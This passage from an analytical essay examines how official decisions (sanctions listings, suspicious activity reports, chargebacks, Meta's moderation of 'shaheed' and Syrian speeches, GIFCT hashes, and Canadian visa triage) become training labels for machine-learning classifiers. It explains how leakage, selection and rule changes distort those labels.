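The two 1s in the third column correctly show that the pool was on the list, but the ruling casts doubt on them as labels for whether OFAC had lawfully put it there. The court found that OFAC had lacked the power to list such programs, so its reasoning counts against that use of the label from the first day.

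Designation also changed who used the service. Cristodaro and colleagues examined Tornado Cash on three blockchains and found that transactions on each fell by more than 90% within a month. They recovered little after delisting. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 weekly deposits came from criminals before the designation, and that afterwards half of the criminals but only 5% of the other users stayed. That would leave 50 criminal deposits and 45 others, raising the criminal share from 10% to 53%, partly because law-abiding people obeyed the sanctions. A model trained on deposits made after the designation would overestimate how suspicious earlier ones were.

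### Labels tied to a date

A developer can avoid some of these problems by storing the date on which each listing began and ended. For a transaction at time t, the label is then

L(t) = 1 if start ≤ t < end, and L(t) = 0 otherwise.

Each address needs its own listing and removal dates. Levin and colleagues note that OFAC first listed 37 Tornado Cash smart contracts, then updated the designation in November 2022 to cover 53 Ethereum addresses. A compliance officer checking whether a payment broke the rules when the customer made it needs L(t), the list as it stood at that time. A list downloaded today isn't enough, because it omits everyone OFAC has since removed.

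Prediction needs more care, because some use of later information is legitimate. Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model could have predicted on 1 August 2022 which addresses OFAC would list within a year. The developer has to use later listings to score the predictions, but the model's inputs and training labels may include only what people knew on 1 August.

Data leakage occurs when later information gets into either of them. Suppose a trader paid into the pool three times in July 2022, and a model uses the number of payments to listed addresses as an input. The trader's count is 0 under the list as it stood that month, but 3 under a list downloaded in 2024. With the later list, the model appears to identify suspicious traders before the designation, but it is using a fact that did not exist yet. Its test score may be excellent, even though a bank running it in July 2022 would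 have had a count of 0.

Mao and colleagues accessed their lists in July 2026 and split the addresses into training and test sets at random rather than by date. Their model's average F1 of 0.839 therefore doesn't show how well it would find addresses before a government lists them. They name testing across time as a next step.

In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) measured how much a related kind of leakage can inflate a score. The usual split of Elliptic++ ignores time, so training and test addresses come from the same weeks. The 55 features also summarise each address's activity over the whole dataset, including activity after the training period. Liang and colleagues matched the anonymised transactions to the public ledger, worked out how to calculate the features, and removed the two problems one at a time. Their new split put addresses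 that first appeared by 18 March 2017 in the training set and later ones in the test set.

| Evaluation | Random forest, F1 | Logistic regression, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original split and features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Split by time, original features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Split by time, features limited to what was known | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The random forest lost most of its apparent skill and its lead over logistic regression, a much simpler model. Illicit addresses made up 5.4% of the training set and 5.3% of the test set, so a change in their frequency can't explain the drop. Splitting the data by time caused the whole drop. Correcting the features as well did not lower the score further. It changed only 1.45% of the training addresses, because most addresses are active only briefly.

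Weber and colleagues split the original Elliptic data by time, but this did not prevent leakage. Liang and colleagues describe an audit by Šafář and others, who found that many of the features summarise the activity of a transaction's addresses over a period that extends past the end of the test period. Transactions that share an address also share these values. A model can therefore classify a new payment by matching its address to one in the training data, without detecting anything illicit about the payment itself.

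Some newer datasets keep the dates. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) uses the blacklists of two large stablecoins and records the block number of every update, which dates it. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) uses evidence of conduct instead of a list. Its researchers searched more than 42 million posts on a hacking forum and manually verified 2,438 addresses with explicit links to illicit activity, which they released with dates. The collection is small and covers only people who discussed their business on one forum, but other researchers can check why an address is in it.

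### Suspicious activity reports

Banks produce a different official label when they send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The legal standard for reporting is low. Above certain minimum amounts, US rules have long required a report when a bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. English courts have held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. Irena's caseworker needed to think a breach was more likely than not, so many customers whom a bank reports would not meet even that standard.

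Banks also have reasons to report more than they need to. A bank that misses a money launderer may face a large fine, whereas the law generally protects a bank that reports an innocent customer in good faith. Suppose a report costs $500 in staff time, and failing to report a launderer costs an average of $1 million. The bank saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above 0.05%. If 10,000 customers each have a 0.1% chance, it reports all of them, and about 10 are launderers. Treating the label "reported" as if it meant "launderer" would mislabel about 9,990 of them.

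If the regulator then doubles the fine, the bank's threshold falls to 0.025%, and the bank begins to label customers whose conduct hasn't changed. Banks with different lawyers or histories of fines may also set different thresholds. A model trained on reports from several banks would learn these differences as though they were differences between customers.

Reports also depend on how the bank searches. Many begin with an automatic alert, for example when a rule flags a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Staff review the alert and decide whether to report. They usually don't review a launderer who triggers no rule, so that customer gets the label 0. Since banks seldom learn what came of their reports, they have little chance to correct the labels. A model that decides which customers staff review could also create a feedback loop, as in Rotterdam.

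Martin Jullum and his co-authors dealt with part of this problem in *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning* (2020), a study at Norway's largest bank, DNB. They trained a model on ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated, transactions that the bank had investigated but not reported, and cases that it had reported. They found that leaving out the second group, as developers commonly do, could make the model worse. That group contains examples of transactions that looked suspicious but that the bank's staff decided not to report. The model was meant to help the bank choose what to investigate by estimating the probability that a transaction should be reported. Reports suit that purpose fairly well, but they would be a much weaker guide to how much laundering the bank had missed.

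Jullum has since worked on insurance, where criminals can launder money through claims. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) used data from a major Norwegian insurer to look for suspicious claims before the company paid them. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Their positive cases were claims that the insurer later reported to the authorities for suspected money laundering. Because staff can check only a small share of claims, they measured how many of the reported claims the models placed within that share.

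Goldar and colleagues found that adding labels from fraud investigations substantially improved the results. They had expected that fraud and laundering might involve similar behaviour, and this could explain the improvement. But an investigator looking for fraud may also be more likely to notice signs of laundering, so the investigation itself could raise the chance of a report. Their measure can't separate these explanations because it counts only the laundering that the insurer reported. To separate them, the insurer would have to investigate some claims chosen at random.

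### Card chargeback codes

Labels for card payments start with the customer. When a cardholder disputes a payment, their bank can reverse it through a chargeback and select a reason code from the card network's list, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The bank relies largely on the cardholder's version of events, although the shop can contest it.

Cardholders often have several months to complain, so the labels arrive late. Suppose criminals make 100 payments in June, and cardholders dispute 40 of them by the end of July and another 50 by the end of October. A model trained in August would be trained on data that labels 60 of the 100 as legitimate. Waiting until November reduces the number of mislabeled payments to 10, but by then the criminals may have changed their methods.

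Some customers dispute purchases they made themselves, either because they don't recognise the shop's name on the statement or because they want to keep the goods without paying. The industry calls the deliberate version "friendly fraud". If the bank selects the fraud code, the training data will label the purchase as stolen-card fraud, even though it was made from the card owner's phone and delivered to the owner's home. A model trained on many such cases may block ordinary purchases by honest customers. But the same code may be the right label for a shop that wants to predict its losses from disputes, because the shop loses the money whoever made the purchase.

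## Content moderation: from a listed group to a forbidden sentence

A bank that matches a customer to a sanctions list can refuse that customer's payment. Social media companies also use government lists, but they have to apply them to posts, and many posts that mention a listed group come from people who don't belong to it. The writer may be praising the group, reporting its crimes or complaining about a road named after one of its leaders. The company therefore still has to classify each sentence after the government has classified the group.

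### From a US list to a deleted post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps its own list of dangerous organisations and individuals. Its published policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, divides the list into two tiers. Tier 1, the stricter, includes every person and group the US government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation, a global terrorist or a drug kingpin. Meta adds others under its own definitions, such as hate groups and people who commit mass shootings.

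Groups in Tier 1 may not have accounts, and the policy also limits what everyone else can post about them. Meta removes "glorification", which includes defending or celebrating a group's violence. It removes "support", which covers raising money, recruiting, and sharing a group's official statements without a caption that reports, neutrally discusses or condemns them. It may also remove "unclear references", such as a photograph of a listed person with no caption. The policy allows users to report that al-Shabab has claimed responsibility for an attack, but Meta removes the post by default if the user's intention is unclear.

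Software and human reviewers enforce these rules together. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. Meta is bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts but not by its policy recommendations. The Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, reports that an Arabic classifier makes the first check of posts under this policy. Meta's reply, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, explains that reviewers mark which policy a post broke and that Meta uses their decisions to train its classifiers. The decisions also improve the store of known violating content that Meta matches new uploads against.

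A US designation can therefore influence a training label several steps later, though outsiders can see some steps better than others.

| Step | What Meta or the Board has documented | What outsiders must infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US designation to Meta's list | Meta's list is at least as extensive as the US lists it draws on | Who else is on it, because Meta does not publish it |
| Meta's list to a rule about posts | The public policy defines the forbidden kinds of post | How far internal guidance differs from the public text |
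| Rule to removal | Classifiers and reviewers both enforce the policy | The score at which software removes a post without review |
| Removal to training label | Reviewers' decisions train classifiers | Which decisions train which classifier, and whether Meta corrects labels after an appeal or a change of rule |

In the appendix to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, from March 2026, Meta said it had finished reviewing the training data for the video classifiers that enforce this policy. It found that the data covered a broad range of countries and violation types, but it is sharing further details only with the Board, confidentially.

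Reviewers' decisions are also selective labels, because Meta deliberately has people review posts that its models handle badly, in order to improve the models.

### What the law decides about a post

US law makes it a crime to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organisation "material support", such as money or services. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court explained that this law does not stop people from speaking in favour of such a group if they act independently of it. The law therefore does not require Meta's ban on glorification and unclear references by ordinary users, which the company chose for itself. The Oversight Board accepts that a private company may sometimes restrict speech more than a state could.

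The label for a post s about a person or group g at time t can be written as

L(s, g, t) = D(g, t) × A(s).

D is 1 if the group g is in Tier 1 at that time. A is 1 if the post does something the policy forbids and no exception applies. Governments supply many values of D, but a designation does not help a reviewer determine A, which depends on the post's caption, tone and purpose. Suppose 10,000 posts name listed groups and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier trained to recognise the names would flag all 10,000 and be wrong about 9,000.

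### The presumption about "shaheed"

Meta presumed that anyone who used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to describe a listed person was praising that person. It removed all such posts it found, without applying its usual exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation.

The Oversight Board found that people also use the word for soldiers who die for their country, victims of terrorism and people killed in natural disasters, and that it can be a first name or surname. Under its rule, Meta would remove a government's press release that used the honorific when confirming a listed person's death. It would also remove a post by a human rights defender who used the word while condemning that person's execution without trial, and a resident's complaint about the state of a road whose official name included it.

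Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It admitted that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not meant as praise, particularly from Arabic speakers. It had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. The rule's advantage was that thousands of reviewers could apply it consistently, whereas judging the intention behind each post is slow and produces more disagreement.

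The Board distinguished between removals that the rule requires and mistakes that it encourages. For example, someone might write a post that calls a murdered relative "shaheed" and condemns the listed people responsible. The post breaks no rule, but a reviewer or classifier could easily remove it by mistake because it contains both the word and a listed name.

Suppose 10,000 posts contain the word, 2,000 of them use it to refer to a listed person, and 400 of those 2,000 celebrate violence. Reviewers who follow the rule perfectly label all 2,000 as violations. A classifier trained on these labels flags the 2,000 and, by mistake, 500 others. Better software could eliminate the 500 mistakes, but it would still flag the 1,600 posts that refer to a listed person without celebrating violence, because their labels are correct under the rule.

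The Board asked Meta to publish each classifier's precision and recall in different languages. In this example, precision measured against the rule is 2,000/2,500, or 80%, but only 400 of the 2,500 flagged posts (16%) celebrate violence. The 80% figure would show that 500 posts were flagged by mistake, but not that 1,600 others were removed under the rule even though they don't celebrate violence. Identifying those 1,600 would require a second set of labels from people who judged what each post meant.

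Even ordinary mistakes can be hard to see in an average. Meta told the Board that it measured accuracy across the whole policy. If 5% of decisions concern "shaheed" and reviewers get 60% of those and 95% of the rest right, overall accuracy is still 93%. Meta has since introduced separate measures for different types of violation within the policy.

### How strong was the case for changing the rule?

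After the Hamas-led attacks of October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, the Oversight Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed group or person. The study is good evidence that the word is common in ordinary mourning, but weaker evidence about the disputed cases, because the researchers could see only posts still online. Any that Meta had removed for praising Hamas were missing. Meta, which had access to the removed posts, told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used the word.

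A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or adopt a more cautious alternative. Some pointed out that terrorist organisations use "shaheed" to glorify people who commit violence, which can help them recruit. Others noted that nobody had good data on the harm caused by the word or the number of harmless posts removed, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority replied that no research had shown the word to cause violence, although a desire for martyrdom had been linked to violence in individual cases. The majority also considered the damage to news reporting and public debate much better established than the danger, and Meta's other rules against glorification and incitement would remain.

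The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. The Board said the exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply even to posts with these signals. Meta had suggested six signals. The Board rejected military language and the destruction of property as too broad, and it left out calls for violence because another policy already covered them.

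Meta tested the proposal by having staff label real posts from countries where the word is common. It concluded that the three signals caught the most harmful content, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt them.

### The rule changed, but what happened to the old labels?

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the change as effectively ending the blanket ban. According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, the Board's data team found that daily posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5% after the change. This fits the idea that Meta had been removing legitimate posts. But the figure covers every use of the word, including uses the old rule allowed, and heavier fighting could also have increased it. A comparison with similar words that the rule had never covered would be more convincing.

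By March 2026 Meta had updated its internal guidance on the word "shaheed" but was still preparing the public version. The published policy does not mention the word, so users have to learn about the rule elsewhere.

The change also leaves conflicting labels in the training data. Reviewers labelled the road complaint a violation under the old rule and would allow it under the new one. If 80% of the training examples of such posts date from before the change, a classifier that cannot distinguish old posts from new ones will give them a violation score of about 0.8. Date-stamped labels like those used for sanctions lists would let a developer separate the two periods.

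But dates would not be enough to repair the old labels. Meta says its reviewers record which policy a post violated, and "Dangerous organisations" is a correct entry both for a post that celebrated a bombing and for one that merely contained the word "shaheed". Someone would have to reread the old posts to find those that are now allowed. Meta has not said whether it did this. The problem matters less for newer classifiers that read a written policy, although developers still need up-to-date labels to test them.

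### A list that is easier to join than to leave

The Oversight Board also examined Meta's list, because the effect of any rule about posts depends on who is listed. In 2022 Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities, most often criminal ones, and applied its delisting process fewer than 10 times. The Board recommended regular audits to remove entries that no longer met the criteria. It also asked Meta to publish how many entities were in each tier and how many were added and removed each year.

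Meta agreed to the audits and to a fuller explanation of its procedure. It refused to publish the totals, arguing that without the full list they would be "data without meaning". It said it would keep testing its classifiers but would not publish the results by language or region. Meta says it keeps the list secret because publication would create security and legal risks and help listed groups avoid enforcement. That argument is stronger for the names than for the totals, since knowing how many others are listed would hardly help a group evade detection.

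Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, sets three conditions for removing a group from its list. The US government must not designate the group as a foreign terrorist organisation, global terrorist or drug kingpin. The group must no longer be involved in violence or hate, and it must not be a symbol of either or a means by which others incite violence or spread hateful propaganda. A US designation is therefore enough to put a group on Meta's list, and the group can stay there after the designation ends. A group that gave up violence ten years ago also stays on Meta's list for as long as the US designates it.

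SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objects that this ties delisting to US politics and is biased against Muslim and Arabic-speaking users. But Meta can't ignore US law, under which a platform that gave a designated organisation an account could face claims that it was providing a service to terrorists. The objection is stronger against restrictions on other people's speech, because the material-support law does not require platforms to restrict people who speak independently of the organisation.

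### Two speeches in Syria

Events in Syria made Meta's list out of date within days. In late 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which the United States and the United Nations had designated a terrorist group, led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts from those weeks.

On 28 November a user who identified as a journalist posted a video of an HTS commander urging his fighters to attack and telling Assad's soldiers to flee, defect or be killed. Another user reported the video, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. On 7 December a public page posted a photograph of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with part of a speech telling fighters to save their bullets for the enemy. Meta's software detected the post, and Meta removed it within minutes. HTS entered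 Damascus the next day, and al-Sharaa became interim president in early 2025.

On 25 February 2025 Meta told its reviewers to allow official communications from al-Sharaa as president. On 20 May it told them to allow other references to him too, including positive ones. It kept the guidance confidential, and the public learned of it only when the Board announced the two cases. The US revoked its designation of HTS as a foreign terrorist organisation on 8 July. When the Board published its decision on 2 October, the UN and several countries still listed the group, and Meta was still considering whether to delist it. In November the UN Security Council removed al-Sharaa, but not HTS, from its sanctions list.

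Anyone reconstructing Meta's labels from the public US lists would get many of them wrong. In March 2025 the US still designated HTS, so the lists would imply that sharing an uncaptioned speech by its leader was a violation, but Meta by then allowed such posts if he had spoken as president. Meta's public policy text was also incomplete. It named three kinds of permitted discussion (reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation), while the reviewers' guidance also included elections, ceasefires, disaster relief, local services and several more.

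The Board agreed that both posts broke Meta's rules on listed groups and on incitement to violence, but a majority ordered Meta to restore them as newsworthy. Assad's government controlled the traditional media, and civilians needed to know where the fighting was heading. The majority thought bystanders sharing the speeches were unlikely to cause further violence, since HTS fighters already had their orders.

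The minority considered the removals justified because both posts relayed influential commanders' orders to kill, without comment, to an audience that included obedient fighters. In its view, the posts contained little that would help a civilian stay safe, and Syrians could find other reports on social media that did not break the rules. The minority also cited earlier decisions about Sudan and Ethiopia in which the Board had supported removing similar material.

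Restored posts are hard to label for training. Labeling these two "allowed" teaches the classifier that a call to shoot the enemy is acceptable, but keeping the label "violation" may cause it to remove the next copy. A developer can solve this by storing two labels, one for whether the post broke a rule and one for whether it should stay online. Meta granted only 32 such exceptions between June 2023 and June 2024, so a single label would nearly always be right but would fail on the exceptions.

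The Board was also concerned that Meta's policies allowed some threats against listed groups but not against regular armies, even armies implicated in serious crimes. Assad's supporters could therefore post threats against HTS that HTS's supporters could not post in return. A classifier trained on the resulting decisions could learn to treat similar language differently depending on which side used it.

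In its December reply, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta agreed to restore the posts and to consider relaxing the rules on listed groups during a crisis. It declined to carry out the formal study of past removals that the Board had recommended. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing the crisis measure.

### Errors in Arabic and Hebrew

In September 2022 BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, published an independent review of how Meta had moderated posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board had called for such a review. BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and left up too much harmful Hebrew content. It found no intentional bias but several kinds of unintentional bias.

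One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software was more likely to find violations in Arabic. If reviewers' decisions then became training data, the Arabic classifier would receive new examples, but there was no Hebrew classifier to improve.

Another cause was the designations. BSR observed that governments' terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. A policy based on those lists will affect Arabic speakers more often, even if every reviewer applies it without prejudice. Some of the extra removals may also have been correct under the policy, because Hamas is a listed group and its supporters write mostly in Arabic. A higher removal rate therefore does not prove a higher error rate, and BSR also examined whether individual decisions were right.

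In one example from the review, an employee of a Meta contractor was using a US Treasury list to update a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and the employee added #AlAqsa. Al-Aqsa is also the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results while people were posting about clashes at the mosque.

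BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) says it committed to carry out 10 of them, partly carry out 4 and assess another 6. It declined one, to fund public research into how platforms' policies should relate to their legal duties on counter-terrorism. Meta said it had to comply with US law on designated groups whatever the effect on particular communities. This explains why those groups can't have accounts, but it doesn't settle how Meta should treat a journalist or mourner who mentions them. Meta also says BSR's review helped prompt the new delisting policy.

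### The shared database that began with the UN's list

Platforms also rely on one another's decisions. In 2017 Meta, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which became an independent organisation in 2019. Its members share a database of hashes, short codes calculated from an image or video. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it can add its hash, and the others can recognise copies without exchanging the video. Each company decides what to do about a match.

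At first the shared database covered only material connected with groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. The companies needed a common standard because governments disagree about who is a terrorist. The UN list at least had international agreement, and a company that used it could not easily be accused of selecting groups for its own political reasons.

But the terrorist groups on that list were overwhelmingly al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Taliban and their associates. A white supremacist who acted alone had no entry, so a video of his attack did not qualify. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 Islamic State videos from the database, labelled 1, and a large sample of other videos, labelled 0. Any white supremacist videos in that sample count as harmless. This is the positive-unlabelled problem again. The chance that a true positive is labelled 1 depends almost entirely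 on its ideology.

The gap became obvious in March 2019, when a gunman live-streamed his murders at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT began to include footage that attackers or their accomplices produced during such events. In 2021 it decided to add attackers' manifestos and branded terrorist publications, among other material. These criteria depend more on the content and less on whether the UN has listed a group, so they cover more kinds of terrorism. They also give companies more discretion than the UN list did.

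The defence of the UN list is reasonable but limited, because the agreement concerned only groups. When the Security Council sanctioned Islamic State, it did not consider whether a 20-second clip of an Islamic State video was propaganda or part of a news report. A company employee made that decision, and a hash can spread a mistake to other platforms faster than a person can correct it. When an entry in Meta's own matching system suddenly produces a large number of matches, Meta now pauses enforcement until someone has reviewed the entry, and stops enforcement permanently if the review takes too long.

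### Drug cartels on a terrorist list

In February 2025 the US State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations. They included the Sinaloa Cartel, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and MS-13. Until then, most groups on the list had political or religious aims.

Meta's policy defines terrorist and criminal organisations separately. A terrorist organisation uses violence to coerce or influence a population or government for a political, religious or ideological aim. A criminal organisation needs only three or more members, a shared name or symbol, and involvement in crimes such as murder, kidnapping or drug trafficking. The Sinaloa Cartel easily fits the second definition, and the policy already uses it as an example of a group to which users may not send aid. Both kinds of organisation belong to Tier 1, so the new designations may have changed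 little about which posts Meta removes.

The cartel listings of 2025 would make a large difference to a developer who uses the US list to label "terrorist content". Suppose the training set has 1,000 posts supporting groups listed before 2025, and 900 of them contain political or religious demands. The developer updates the list and adds 1,000 posts supporting cartels, of which 100 contain such demands. The share of positive examples with these demands falls from 90% to 50%. The classifier now gives more weight to displays of guns, cash and drugs, and may begin to flag ordinary songs about traffickers as terrorist content. It might also become worse at recognising a small political group that posts no pictures of these things.

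The new labels still suit a model that predicts support for groups on the US list. A developer who wants to detect political violence would do better to keep Meta's distinction between terrorism and organised crime and train on separate labels for each.

### Labels built from the elements of an offence

Laws against hate speech are a more direct starting point because they apply to what a person expressed. A 2008 EU framework decision requires member states to make it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code contains a similar offence, with further conditions such as whether the statement could disturb the public peace.

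Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, turned the EU rule into an annotation task. Deciding whether a post is punishable normally requires legal training, so they divided the decision into simpler questions about the target and about what the writer was doing to it. In simplified form, the label is

punishable = protected target × forbidden conduct,

where each part is 1 or 0. "Attack every landlord you meet" incites violence, but landlords are not a protected group. "My neighbours are Muslim" mentions a protected group without inciting anything. Both posts get the label 0, for different reasons.

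Zufall and her co-authors found that people without legal training could answer the smaller questions consistently. Classifiers had difficulty learning the final label directly and did better when they learned the target and the conduct separately. Separate answers also let a reviewer see why the software flagged a post.

Researchers usually measure consistency with a statistic that corrects for chance, because simple agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 posts as punishable, but only 25 posts are on both lists. They agree on 950 posts, or 95%. If each had marked 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Researchers can then ask separate questions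 to find out whether the two disagree about which groups the law protects or about what counts as incitement.

These labels are still not court verdicts. A judge can consider the speaker's intention and the surrounding conversation, and must apply the criminal standard of proof. An annotator may see one post for half a minute. The law also covers only the worst speech, so a platform with stricter rules needs additional labels.

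The same method would work for the new "shaheed" rule. A reviewer could record separately whether the post refers to a listed person, shows a weapon, advocates using one, mentions a designated attack, breaks another rule or reports the news. If Meta later decided to stop removing posts for showing a weapon, it could recalculate the labels from those answers without anyone rereading the posts.

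## Immigration: past decisions as the correct answer

A visa officer has to predict what an applicant will do after arriving in the country, whereas a content moderator judges a post that already exists. If the officer refuses the visa, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. A developer who trains a model on past visa files uses officers' decisions as the correct answers.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

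Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using machine learning in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. It updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the process, partly from interviews with civil servants:

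1. Experienced officers write rules that pick out complex applications, such as those with signs of a criminal record or those that need extra documents. These go to an officer in the usual way.
2. A second set of rules, which a machine-learning program found in past applications, sorts the rest into three tiers.
3. The system approves the eligibility of tier 1 applicants, meaning that they meet the requirements for a visitor visa. Officers assess eligibility in tiers 2 and 3.
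4. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility, which covers matters such as crime and security, and makes the final decision.

Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* explains the second set of rules, using government records released through access-to-information requests. The program builds a decision tree, a series of questions that splits past applications into smaller and smaller groups. It tries millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to predict whether an application was approved or refused. If officers approved 1,990 of the 2,000 past applications in one group, the questions that define the group can become a rule with 99.5% confidence. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the same aim of estimating how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Staff review the rules before use,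 and the system can't add new ones on its own.

The National Research Council, another federal body, reviewed the method in 2018 and called it excellent. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, report that the review discussed a shortage of refusals in the data and the use of under-sampling, which means leaving out some of the common cases so that the program pays more attention to the rare ones. (Nalbandian says the training data came from approved applications, but the review and the Meurrens Law records indicate that it included refusals too.)

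Under-sampling changes what a confidence figure means, much as the surplus of positive cases did in Amsterdam's Smart Check. If officers refuse 10% of applicants and the developers remove approved files until refusals make up half the data, a group with a 95% approval rate in the reduced data would have a 99.4% approval rate in the full data.

The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks. IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

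### Approval, eligibility and overstaying

Canadian law requires visitors to establish that they will leave when their authorised stay ends, and an officer must be satisfied that they will. A record of approval or refusal could therefore be used as a label for whether the visitor would leave, whether the visitor established this, or whether the officer was satisfied.

| Question | What could answer it | Who has an answer |
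| --- | --- | --- |
| Would an officer approve this application? | An officer's decision | Everyone whose application an officer has decided |
| Does this person meet the legal requirements? | A careful review of the evidence, sometimes by a court | The few people whose cases someone re-examines |
| Will this person leave on time? | What the visitor does | Only people whom Canada admits |

Das and colleagues quote a Reddit post about a man who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. He reported having C$1,500 for the stop. The refusal letter said that his finances were insufficient and that the officer was not satisfied he would leave. The story comes from an anonymous friend, so it may leave out something important. A training set would label the case a refusal whether or not the officer applied the law reasonably, and nobody can know whether the man would have caught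 his second flight.

Because the records don't show whether refused applicants would have overstayed, the overstay rate for all applicants can be very uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people submit almost identical applications, officers approve 800 of them, and 16 of the 800 overstay. The overstay rate among those admitted is 2%. If all 1,000 had been admitted, the rate could have been anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the 200 refused applicants overstayed, to 21.6%, if all of them did. As with rejected loan applicants, the department could narrow this range by admitting a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra overstays.

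Nalbandian reports that IRCC tracks the "adverse behaviour" of people it admits when deciding whether to change the model. Bellissimo (2022), an immigration lawyer, says in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, a brief to Parliament, that data on "non-compliant" visitors go into retraining. Such data are closer to the legal question than an officer's approval is, but they can reveal only wrong approvals, because someone wrongly refused never gets the chance to comply.

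If the purpose is to save officers' time, their approval is a reasonable target for the model to predict. The system acts alone only when the model predicts that an officer would agree, and it leaves the rest to officers. But the model also learns any prejudice in the past decisions. If officers have refused too many sound applications from one country, new applicants from there are less likely to reach tier 1, so they wait longer and face a review that others avoid.

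There is some evidence of such prejudice. Bellissimo cites a 2021 report on focus groups of IRCC employees, which described staff calling certain African nations "the dirty 30". New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that a parliamentary committee investigated low study permit approval rates for French-speaking Africans, which had fallen to 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Machine learning probably did not cause the low rates, because the study permit sorting tool uses only rules that officers wrote, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The focus groups and the committee's findings do not measure bias in visitor visa decisions, but they are good reason to check for it before using those decisions as labels.

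### What the safeguards test

IRCC's main safeguard is that its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. Officers can also overturn an automatic finding of eligibility. According to the department's impact assessment, which Das and colleagues analysed, officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis of a file.

As a blind check, the department also sends 10% of tier 1 applications to officers each day for a full review, without telling them that the system has already approved the applicants' eligibility. Nalbandian reports that officers and the system agreed 99% of the time from launch until February 2020. This is strong evidence that the system rarely approves people whom officers would refuse. If officers approve 90% of all applicants, a system that chose which applications to approve at random would agree with them only about 90% of the time.

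However, the check covers only tier 1. If 300 equally simple applications were in tier 2, the agreement rate would still be 99%. The check also uses the officers' decisions as the correct answers, as training did, so it can't detect a mistake that officers and the model share.

Officers may be able to guess the system's result even if they don't see its analysis. If 500 of 1,000 applications are in tier 1, officers would assess the eligibility of 50 of those for the check, plus the 500 others. An officer who receives one of these 550 files can be 91% sure that the system did not approve it. IRCC says it teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse an application.

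### The criticism in 2026

Das and colleagues compared the impact assessment and the peer review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One forum user was planning to apply for a permit because of a time-sensitive job offer. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents' support, but worried that their visas would be refused again. Others guessed at how much money an applicant needs in the bank and whether having a US visa speeds up the process. Das and colleagues conclude that documents that make the system understandable to auditors do little for applicants.

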